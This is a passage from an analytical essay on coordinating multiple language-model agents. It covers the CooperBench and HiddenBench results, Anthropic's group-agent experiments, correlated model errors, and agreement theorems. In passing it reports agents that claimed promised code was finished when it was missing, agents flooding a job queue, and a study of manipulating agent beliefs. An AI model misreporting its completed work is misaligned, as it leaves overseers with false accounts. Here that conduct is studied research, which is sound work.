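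Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable choice a commitment, and the purpose of coordination is to enforce commitments. The three agents therefore don't need to coordinate to share the statement "no supplier in the eight directories searched so far". They need to coordinate when someone orders the redesign of the kettle. This supports the third view for commitments but not for gathering information. Even for commitments, the theorem doesn't require a single agent, since a lock or a consensus procedure would also work, but a single agent is often simplest.

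Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to language models. The first is that facts are only ever added. But a supplier can stop making a part, so the list of suppliers is safe only if each entry has a date, such as "offered the part on 3 March". The second is that a program gives the same output whenever it has the same facts. A language model can answer the same question differently five minutes apart, so although a task that fails the test certainly needs some coordination, agents may disagree even on a task that passes.

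### CooperBench: two agents, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much is lost when agents split closely connected work. It contains 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries, and each task calls for two new features in the same program. The researchers checked that the features were compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks their own solutions to the two features made conflicting edits.

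In the paired condition, each agent gets one feature and cannot see the other's assignment. It works in its own copy of the code and can message its partner at any time. Software then merges the two copies and tests both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing the same work. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall would be expected if each extra agent brought another feature that could fail. But if every feature had the same independent chance of success, a 68.6% rate for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four, well above the actual rates.

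Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but made no significant difference to success. Pairs with a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly and still failed because the agents never discussed which parameter values to use, the kind of implicit decision that Yan warned about.

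Khatua and colleagues also read through 50 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent knows its partner's plan but works as if the partner were not carrying it out | 42% | An agent knew where its partner would insert some code but proceeded as if that code would not exist |
| An agent does not do what it promised | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported it finished, but the code was missing |
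| An agent does not pass on information or answer questions | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no reply |

In the largest group, the information had already reached the agent, so a better channel would have changed little. This supports the third view over the second, because an agent working alone can look at all the code. However, the tasks are a hard test because they assign two agents to overlapping code, which Anthropic's guide advises against. The benchmark therefore shows the harm done by a bad split but is weaker evidence about a good one. It also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are more than a year old.

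### Groups of 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 used newer models and much larger groups. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game for people to play. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all the agents shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that takes effect once someone merges it.

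Anthropic measured what fraction of pull requests the groups merged and how much the agents worked on each other's files. For the second measure, it averaged the proportion of each file that other agents had written over all the files an agent had worked on, weighting each file by how much of the agent's own code it contained. Suppose an agent puts 90% of its code in a file that only it has touched, and 10% in a file that others wrote 80% of. Its score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which means it hardly shares code.

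| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both groups abandoned many of them because of conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem by leaving each file almost entirely to one agent, which is close to the third view, though they weren't instructed to do so. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work.

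Sonnet 5's result suggests that separate files worked around a weakness in older models, and that later models may need them less. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that multi-agent systems would become nearly universal as developers trained models for teamwork instead of relying on clever prompts. But all the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and no way to play at human speed. The group accepted each merged change, but that does not show that the parts made sense together.

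In one variant of the experiment, agents were told to take assignments from a chief executive agent, but this made little difference. When a chief only assigns work, the agents doing it still make most of the implicit decisions, so the result is stronger evidence against hierarchy as a simple fix than against having one agent make the decisions itself.

Anthropic's search for security flaws was much easier to split among agents. The CALM theorem helps explain why, because a flaw in a fixed version of a program remains a flaw whatever other agents find later. But whether a reported flaw is new depends on all the earlier reports, and Anthropic left that judgement to a single arbiter agent.

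The agents that shared a forum used about 100,000 tokens for each flaw they found, compared with about 310,000 for the agents with assigned places to search. About half of the forum group's flaws were outside the core code, where the assigned agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the forum group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search elsewhere rather than from cooperation, although its agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

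### Which tasks gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) made the broadest comparison. It covered 260 configurations, with models from three companies, six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work: a single agent, independent agents, a group with a central coordinator, a group without one, and a mixture. It kept tools, instructions and computing budgets the same so that differences would come from the organisation. No arrangement was best for every task, and the wrong one made performance worse.

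ZURB's *Five agents is not a strategy* gives figures from a Google Research test of 180 configurations, apparently an earlier version of the same study. On tasks where each reasoning step depends on the previous one, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On tasks with parts that could run in parallel, groups did up to 81% better. The 81% is the best case, so it doesn't show the typical gain on parallel tasks.

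There may also be a practical limit on group size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built web applications, and tokens per agent were lowest in groups of about eight. Larger groups used more tokens, both per agent and in total. Token use doesn't measure quality, and an agent in a larger group may use fewer tokens because it has less to do. Still, the number of pairs of agents whose work might clash grows much faster than the group, from 28 pairs with eight agents to 3,160 with 80.

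### What one agent cannot hold

A single agent's context is finite, and its answers can get worse well before the context is full. Software can compress the history into a summary, and Cognition trained a model to do this for Devin. But a summary can leave out a detail the agent needs later. If it drops the scheduled discount email, the retailer's single agent will lack information at 9:30 that it had when it acted at 9:00. It will close the product page and let the email go out at 10:00, just as the three agents did.

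A single agent can also act on information that has gone stale since its last reading. It would still have had a stock figure of 40 between 9:20 and 9:30, so it needs the first view's version checks before any action it cannot undo. If the agent stops working, all its decisions have to wait.

Dividing the work by product keeps each agent's context small, but few divisions make the agents fully independent. The kettle agent and the toaster agent, for example, share a purchasing budget and a warehouse. The retailer can give each agent a fixed amount to spend, so that neither needs information about the other's purchases. But then the kettle agent may run out of money in a week when the toaster agent has plenty unspent. If the agents share one budget instead, somebody has to approve each purchase, and the retailer again needs coordination.

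Some agents can't be combined because they have different owners. The retailer will not give a supplier's sales agent access to the retailer's maximum price, and the supplier also has information it won't share. The two companies can still assign each decision to one side, with the retailer choosing the quantity and the supplier setting the delivery date. Each agent then has to act on what the other reports.

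## Fourth view: one shared source is the greater danger

Suppose a warehouse worker scans a delivery of 40 kettles into the database, but the boxes go back onto the truck by mistake. The database shows 40 units and the shelves are empty. All three agents read 40, so the pricing agent schedules its discount email, the purchasing agent orders nothing, and the stock agent leaves the product page open. Their copies are current, and each could correctly state what the others have read. A single agent in charge of the kettle would have made the same mistakes. The retailer would probably learn of the problem from customers.

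On the fourth view, an error shared by all the agents is worse than the disagreements that the other three views try to remove. Disagreement gives somebody a chance to notice a mistake, but agents that share an error seem to confirm it by agreeing. The retailer should therefore keep some of its agents' information separate, even if this sometimes makes them disagree.

### Five agents and one document

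The case for separate sources starts from an argument about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose five agents have to decide whether a supplier is reliable. Each uses its own source, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority vote is right if at least three of them are right, which has a probability of

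10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 such agents the figure is about 98%. If all five agents instead rely on the same document, which is right 70% of the time, they are all right or all wrong. The vote is then right only as often as the document, and 20 more agents relying on it would not improve accuracy.

Real groups usually fall somewhere between these cases, because members who see the same evidence can still read it differently. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors cancels out individual misreadings but can't correct errors in the evidence they share. If a document has a one-in-five chance of being misleading, the majority of a thousand careful agents reading it will be right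 about 80% of the time.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) tested this with a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and calculated each company's revenue from three figures. Each memo was slightly inaccurate. Bara then combined several reports into one estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The calculation treated the reports as independent.

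The interval contained the truth 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Each extra report narrowed the interval but added very little information. Averaging 32 reports reduced the typical error from about 96 to about 87, for companies whose revenue averaged around 500. When Bara used 16 reports on 16 different memos, the typical error was about 23 and the interval contained the truth 93% of the time.

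Rereading helped so little partly because copies of the model tended to make the same arithmetic mistakes on the same memo. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but it couldn't correct errors in the memo itself.

It is also hard to tell from the reports alone how many sources they draw on. Bara tried software that groups reports with similar wording and counts each group once. Changing the style of the explanations altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while increasing the number of memos behind four reports from one to four altered it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Software that has to discount repeated evidence therefore needs a record of where each report came from.

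A second reader doesn't solve the problem either if it starts from the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read a shared feed containing true fragments that suggested a false rumour. More than half still accepted the rumour under the paper's two safeguards, a majority vote and a judge that could see the original fragments.

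### The United Airlines story of September 2008

A well-documented stock market case shows how far one bad source can spread. United Airlines' parent company had filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Early on Sunday 7 September 2008, Google's news crawler, a program that collects articles from the web, found an article about that filing on the *South Florida Sun Sentinel* newspaper's website. The only date near the text was 7 September 2008, according to Google's *Update on United Airlines story* (2008), so the crawler could not tell that the article was old, and neither could many human readers.

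For about 33 hours the mistake did no visible harm, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On Monday morning, a reporter for an investment newsletter searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the article. The reporter trusted the date partly because the same page had an item about Hurricane Ike, which was then in the news, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*. The reporter posted a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals traders around the world use.

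The shares fell by as much as 76% in a few minutes, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. More than 15 million shares changed hands in those minutes, according to PBS's *United Airlines tallies damage from false stock report*. The price only partly recovered once the report was known to be false. *The persistent effects of a false news shock*, a Federal Reserve study, found that the shares ended the day 11.2% down and were still unusually low three trading sessions later.

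Automated reading clearly played a part, because Google's crawler gave an old article a new date. A person then brought the article to the market's attention. The role of automated trading is much less certain. The Finextra blog post *The downside of automated trading* states that the Bloomberg item prompted trading programs to sell. In *Artificial Intelligence/ Natural Stupidity*, Derman relays a *New York Times* account that news-scanning programs sold first, and other programs sold when they detected the falling price. Derman doubted that anyone would let a machine trade on a headline it had detected by itself. Programs may well have deepened the fall, but neither post offers trading records, and the evidence doesn't show that programs started it.

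The newsletter's founder realized within minutes that something was wrong by looking for a second source. He told Catholic Online that he checked the other stories on Bloomberg and found that "we were the only ones reporting this". His newsletter did not normally break news, so he asked Bloomberg to remove the item. Traders could have made the same check, but a trader who waited while others sold would lose money even if the story was false.

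### Morris and Shin's model of public information

In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) built a mathematical model of people who want to be right but also want to do what others do. In this model, true but imprecise public information can leave everyone worse off, even if they all behave rationally.

Suppose a large number of pricing agents, each working for a different shop, have to set a price for the same kettle. The best price, θ, depends on demand, which no agent knows exactly. Each agent *i* has two pieces of information:

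- a public signal *y*, such as a market report that every agent reads
- a private signal *x*ᵢ, such as sales in its own shop

Each signal equals θ plus a random error, and errors in different signals are independent. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means a more accurate signal. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β.

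Agent *i* sets a price *a*ᵢ and receives the payoff

*u*ᵢ = −(1 − *r*)(*a*ᵢ − θ)² − *r*(*L*ᵢ − *L̄*)

The first part penalizes an agent for missing the best price. In the second part, *L*ᵢ is the average squared distance between agent *i*'s price and everybody else's, and *L̄* is the average of *L*ᵢ over all agents. An agent therefore gains when its price is closer to everybody else's than the average agent's is. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, sets how much this gain matters. Gains and losses from the second part cancel out across the group, so the group as a whole benefits only from prices close to θ.

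An agent does best by choosing a weighted average of its estimate of θ and its estimate of the average price, with weights 1 − *r* and *r*. Everyone has read the market report, so the report is a better guide to other agents' prices than an agent's own sales are. Other agents reason the same way, which makes the report a better guide still. Once each agent has taken this into account, the weight on the public signal is

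α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

An agent that cared only about θ would use α/(α + β), which is smaller. The expected loss, meaning the average squared distance between the agents' prices and θ, is

(α + β(1 − *r*)²) / (α + β(1 − *r*))²

For *r* = 0.75 and private precision β = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Public precision α | Actual weight on the public signal | Weight that best fits θ | Expected loss |
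|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A report one-tenth as precise as each agent's own sales data raises the expected loss by a third. With a weight of 0.09, the report would have reduced the loss to 0.91, but the agents give it three times that weight because they expect others to do the same.

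More precise private signals always help in this model. The public signal has a further disadvantage if the group depends on the average of all the prices, as a manufacturer that supplies every shop might. Errors in thousands of private signals nearly cancel out in the average, but an error in the public signal does not. Morris and Shin also point out that agents that give little weight to their private information have less reason to pay for it. An agent that almost always follows the database gains little from a shelf count, so its owner may stop paying for one.

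How far this applies to AI agents depends on *r*. If an agent is told only to give its best estimate, *r* is 0 and it has no reason to overweight the public signal. *r* is high if the agent is rewarded for matching the others, or if its plan fails unless they make a similar choice.

### Why the harmful range is narrow

Newspapers and economists took the result as a warning that central banks might publish too much. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with the same main title as the original paper, argued that the model mostly supports publication. A small improvement in the public signal does harm only if

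α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5 or less, better public information always helps. The right-hand side peaks at 1/8, when *r* = 0.75, so the public signal must be at least eight times as noisy as each private signal before a slight improvement in it can make things worse. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any single trader does.

A public signal is better than none if α is greater than a different threshold, β(2*r* − 1), which is half the private precision when *r* is 0.75. This threshold is always below β, so a shared source at least as precise as each agent's own information always reduces the loss.

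Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply printed with Svensson's comment. They added that the threshold can be high when agents care mostly about matching each other. If *r* is 0.95, for example, a public signal must be at least 90% as precise as a private signal to be worth having.

For the kettle retailer, then, a well-kept warehouse database is worth sharing even though it is sometimes wrong. An agent without it would have to guess the stock from sales figures or old emails, which are probably much less precise. An old wiki page or an unchecked summary from another agent may fall below the threshold, especially if the agents have good information of their own. The model's numbers wouldn't apply exactly, because it assumes errors follow a bell curve, while a wiki page is more likely to be right for years and then completely wrong.

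The model also assumes that the public signal's error is independent of the errors in the private signals. Morris and colleagues drop this assumption in an example with two agents whose private signals partly share an error. A central bank can publish either its best estimate, which partly repeats the shared error, or a less precise figure that doesn't. When *r* is 0.5 and all the random errors are equally large, the expected loss is 0.50 if the bank publishes nothing, 0.39 if it publishes its best estimate and 0.35 if it publishes the less precise figure.

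An AI-written summary of web pages the agents have already read would be like the bank's best estimate. It might be more accurate than any single page, but it would repeat errors the agents already have. A rougher figure from the supplier's own records could be more useful.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Giving agents separate sources is less useful if they misinterpret them in the same way. Recent measurements suggest that using models from several companies, as many products now do, reduces this problem much less than one would expect.

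Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models from different companies the same search results and asked them 1,189 questions about whether certain events had happened, such as an election win. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

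The vote was in fact right 82.9% of the time. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones.

Missing evidence explains some of these shared errors. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. The search returned ten pages about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned him, and all three models wrongly answered no. Another question asked whether the S&P 500 share index had risen above a certain level in 2025. All ten pages were forecasts from earlier years, and the models again all wrongly answered no. A fourth model would probably have made the same mistakes, but a second search might have found the right answers.

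In other cases the evidence was there and all three models misread it. Kota's experiment doesn't separate the two causes, because the models never had different search results. Several studies in which models did no searching show that the models themselves account for a good deal of the correlation.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. To express the overlap in their errors, Kohli used a formula from survey research. If *n* voters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

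*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

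*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| | Best single model | Majority vote | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota, 3 models | 82.4% | 82.9% | about 91% |
| Kohli, 9 models | 71.8% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | not reported |

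For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model was right, but a vote could not show which one. The comparison slightly favors the best single model, because the researchers identified it only after marking the answers.

Even in a larger group, no method of choosing among the models' answers can also get a question right if every model is wrong about it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Pairwise correlations, which most studies report, can therefore understate how often a whole group fails. However, Chen found that a varied group beat a uniform one when the models were equally good.

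Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit of mixing companies is small. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 7% reduces it to 2.8%, so in this example a modest gain in accuracy helps more than a modest gain in variety.

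This example uses the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same company and from different companies. They read each model's judgements from its internal activity instead of its written answers. Both models in a same-company pair accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another way of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-company pairs, so mixing companies has almost no benefit.

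More capable models won't necessarily make more varied errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, accurate models were more likely than weak ones to give the same wrong answer. People's errors seem to vary more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while typical figures for human forecasters are between 0.1 and 0.3.

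Agreement between models is still useful evidence. In Kota's test, all three models gave the same answer with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. The retailer could let agents settle such cases and send the rest to a person. But the Glen Powell question shows that a missing page can lead all the models to the same wrong answer, so a person should also check some of the unanimous answers.

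### Similar agents, similar actions

Agents can also cause trouble by acting alike when none has the facts wrong. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the 18 agents that picked the same branch name had no false information about the project.

Anthropic found this in other tasks too. In a writing workshop, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When a group was told to build something impressive, more than half of its agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. In a repeated game where players earn most by cooperating, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

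The job queue that agents flooded with 2.4 million requests is the clearest example of harm. One agent checking it constantly would have caused little trouble, but every agent decided to do the same. Reid and colleagues call this general risk "monoculture collapse", after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

These results are weak evidence about shared sources in particular, because the agents had similar models and prompts as well as similar information. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Its proposed remedy for the queue, a forum where agents can agree on rules, is also a form of sharing. The agents needed a common rule that would make them act at different times.

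Language models seem to have difficulty choosing different actions from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had models and people play games in which players sometimes had to choose the same action and sometimes different ones. The models were much better than people at matching each other and much worse at differing, even though they identified the right strategy in their written reasoning. When two purchasing agents both see an empty warehouse, only one should place the order, and having software assign it to one of them is probably safer than leaving them to work it out.

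Models do not always follow the crowd, however. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee ran a classic test of herding on language models. Each player gets a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier players did. The models followed their private clue 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. The models ignored their own clue to copy others in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. But the models copied more when they were told to maximise profit and copying was profitable, as Morris and Shin's model would predict.

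### The cost when agents must act together

The fourth view is weakest when a task needs every agent to make the same choice. Suppose the five agents, each right 70% of the time, now have to act on their own conclusions, and the job succeeds only if all five act correctly. They succeed 17% of the time (0.7⁵) with independent sources and 70% of the time with one shared document. The differences that made the vote more accurate now make the joint action more likely to fail. In the ambulance experiment, either rule for pulling over would have cleared a path, and the danger came from the two drivers following different rules.

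Morris and Shin's conclusion depends on the same point, because in their model the group gains nothing from matching prices. Suppose instead that the five shops belong to one chain, which loses customers when its prices differ, and count the spread of prices around their average as an equal part of the loss. With *r* at 0.75 and private precision at 1, the same formulas, used as an approximation for a small group, give a total loss of 2.00 with no public signal. With the poor signal of precision 0.1, the error in the prices rises to 1.33 but the spread falls from 1.00 to 0.51, for a total of 1.84, so the source that was harmful before is now slightly better than none. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that models that give weight to the spread of actions lead to different conclusions.

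Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, study a wider class of such cases. They confirm that when agents want to match each other, their actions respond more to public information and the group's average behaviour becomes more volatile. Whether that is bad depends on how much the group as a whole gains from matching.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a related defence of uniformity, arguing that the usual objections to having one algorithm make all the decisions of a certain kind either fail or are not decisive. It also warns against relying on the comparison with farming. The risk that a field with one crop will fail completely doesn't by itself show that decisions are better when different algorithms make them.

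Agents can often get most of the benefit of separate sources without acting on separate conclusions. The five agents can each consult their own source, report before they see each other's answers, and then all act on the majority's answer. All five then act correctly 84% of the time, compared with 70% when they all use the shared document and 17% when each acts on its own answer. Agents that discuss their findings before reporting may settle on an answer too early. All the reports, including those that contradict the result, need to stay available after the vote so that someone can revise the result later.

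In the kettle example, one independent check may be worthwhile before an action that nobody can undo, though five sources would be excessive. Suppose the database wrongly shows kettles in stock on 2% of days, and a camera watching the shelf misses an empty shelf 5% of the time. If the two errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1% of days. Reading the database a second time would leave the error rate at 2%. When the camera and the database disagree, the pricing agent can't tell which is right, but it can hold the email until someone checks the shelf.

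## Do agents find and correct their differences by talking?

If the retailer's three agents reliably found their differences in ordinary conversation, it could put them in one channel, and one of them would eventually mention that the kettles were gone. The retailer would then have less need for the version checks, change notices and reply deadlines in the first two views. If agents don't do this reliably, software has to find the differences for them.

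### What ideal reasoners can achieve by talking

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two ideal reasoners with the same prior cannot knowingly hold different opinions. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. After seeing its own evidence, each reasoner has a posterior, its new probability for some claim. If both posteriors are common knowledge, they are equal.

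To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that agent A gives the claim a 70% probability and agent B gives it 40%. A's evidence sorts all the situations that fit what is common knowledge into groups. A's posterior is 70% in every group, so the claim's probability across all the situations is 70%. B's evidence sorts the same situations into different groups, each with a posterior of 40%, so the claim's overall probability is 40%. This is a contradiction, because agents with a shared prior must have the same overall probability for the claim.

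*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists four assumptions that the proof of Aumann's agreement theorem uses but the theorem does not state. Two of them are that the agents have common knowledge of which prior they share and common knowledge that each revises it by the standard rule of probability. Agents built on different language models meet neither condition.

Two ideal reasoners can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that the two always end with the same probability if the evidence can take only finitely many forms. However, for any *n*, there is a case in which each repeats their own conflicting probability for *n* − 1 steps and they agree only on the next.

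Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the number of bits two agents must exchange depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much each knows. To come within ε of each other with high probability, they need on the order of 1/ε² bits. But they must also compute between messages, and Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε is 0.1.

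### How two agents can agree and still miss the answer

Agents can agree without having pooled their information. In the smallest example, agent A sees a bit *x* and agent B sees a bit *y*. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both agents must state the probability that *x* equals *y*.

| | *y* = 0 | *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | Equal | Different |
| *x* = 1 | Different | Equal |

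Suppose both bits are 1. A sees only its own bit, *x*, so it puts the probability that the bits are equal at 50%. B sees only the other bit and gives the same answer. They agree immediately, but neither learns anything from the other's answer, because each agent would also have answered 50% if its bit had been 0. They could repeat "50%" forever. If A instead told B that *x* is 1, B would know that the bits are equal.

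Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare when agents announce exact probabilities, because an exact number usually reveals the evidence behind it. Suppose *y* is 1 with a probability of 60%. A now answers 60% if *x* is 1 and 40% if *x* is 0, so B can work out *x* from A's answer. If the probability were 50.1%, B could still work out *x* from an exact answer of 50.1% or 49.9%, but would learn nothing about *x* if A said "about 50%". Language models mostly give round figures, or recommendations with no figure, so such cases may be common among them.

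Whether agreement is trustworthy depends on how the pieces of information combine. Two separate counts of the same shelf are normally substitutes, because the second count is less useful to someone who already has the first. The two bits, *x* and *y*, are complements, because each is useful only with the other. Learning *x* cuts the average squared error of the estimate from 1/4 to 0 for someone who knows *y*, but does not cut it at all for someone who knows neither bit.

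Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, proved that if two agents' information stays substitutable at every stage of the conversation, then when they nearly agree, they are also close to the answer they would give with all their information combined. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) extends this to larger groups. By that paper's measure of information, *n* agents who are within ε of consensus have at most *n*ε left to pool.

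The two kettle facts are complements, meaning that they point to a problem mainly when combined. A discount email is harmless if there are kettles to sell, and running out of kettles does little harm if nobody is advertising them. The pricing agent and the stock agent could each sensibly answer "probably not" if asked whether anything is wrong, because each has only one of the facts.

Agents can give matching answers several times in a row and still have more to learn from each other. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a case in which two perfect reasoners take turns to answer 25%, four times in all, and then both switch to 75%. Each repetition gave the listener new information because it ruled out situations in which the speaker would have been certain. Software that ends a discussion as soon as the agents agree would have stopped this one before they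 reached 75%.

### Four agents and an evacuation

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested how language models handle such cases. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four agents must decide where to evacuate people.

| Who has the facts | Facts |
|---|---|
| All four agents | West City is across a bridge and has hotels with supplies. East Town is through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a driveway, walking trails and a school without privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. |
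| Agent 1 only | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 only | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| Agent 3 only | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Agent 4 only | A massive fire blocks the truck |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst option. But combining the facts about the river and the dam shows that the bridge is about to flood, and combining those about the truck and the fire shows trouble at the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, by the driveway. None of the four private facts is alarming enough on its own, and nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

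Li and colleagues wrote three tasks and adapted five from studies of people. GPT-4.1 generated another 200, of which 57 passed a check. A task passed if GPT-4.1 agents were at least 80% correct when they had all the facts and at most 20% correct when they had only their own share.

They then ran the tasks on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Before any discussion, the agents in a group were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. After discussion the average was 30.1%. Single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

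People fail at this too. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, while GPT-4.1 scored 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half the gap for people and under a third of it for GPT-4.1.

Longer conversations did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 groups scored 11% after 5 rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20, though the margins of error are wide enough that the drop between 15 and 20 rounds may be chance.

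Larger groups generally did worse. With GPT-4.1, accuracy after discussion was 51% for groups of three, 32% for four, 18% for five, 28% for six and 2% for seven. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each group size had its own tasks, and the three largest sizes had only five tasks each. It still suggests that adding agents to cover more sources may reduce accuracy.

### Disclosure makes most of the difference

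Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks to find out where the groups went wrong. In one version, the software attached everything an agent had received to its first message. In another, an extra agent acted as secretary and summarised each round.

In a third version, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds of this, each agent summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts, then voted.

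| Correct answers | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | not reported |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | not reported |

The agents used the facts once these were in the conversation, but they mostly failed to bring them up. Telling agents to share helped much less than making sharing automatic. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their accuracy only from 23% to 47%.

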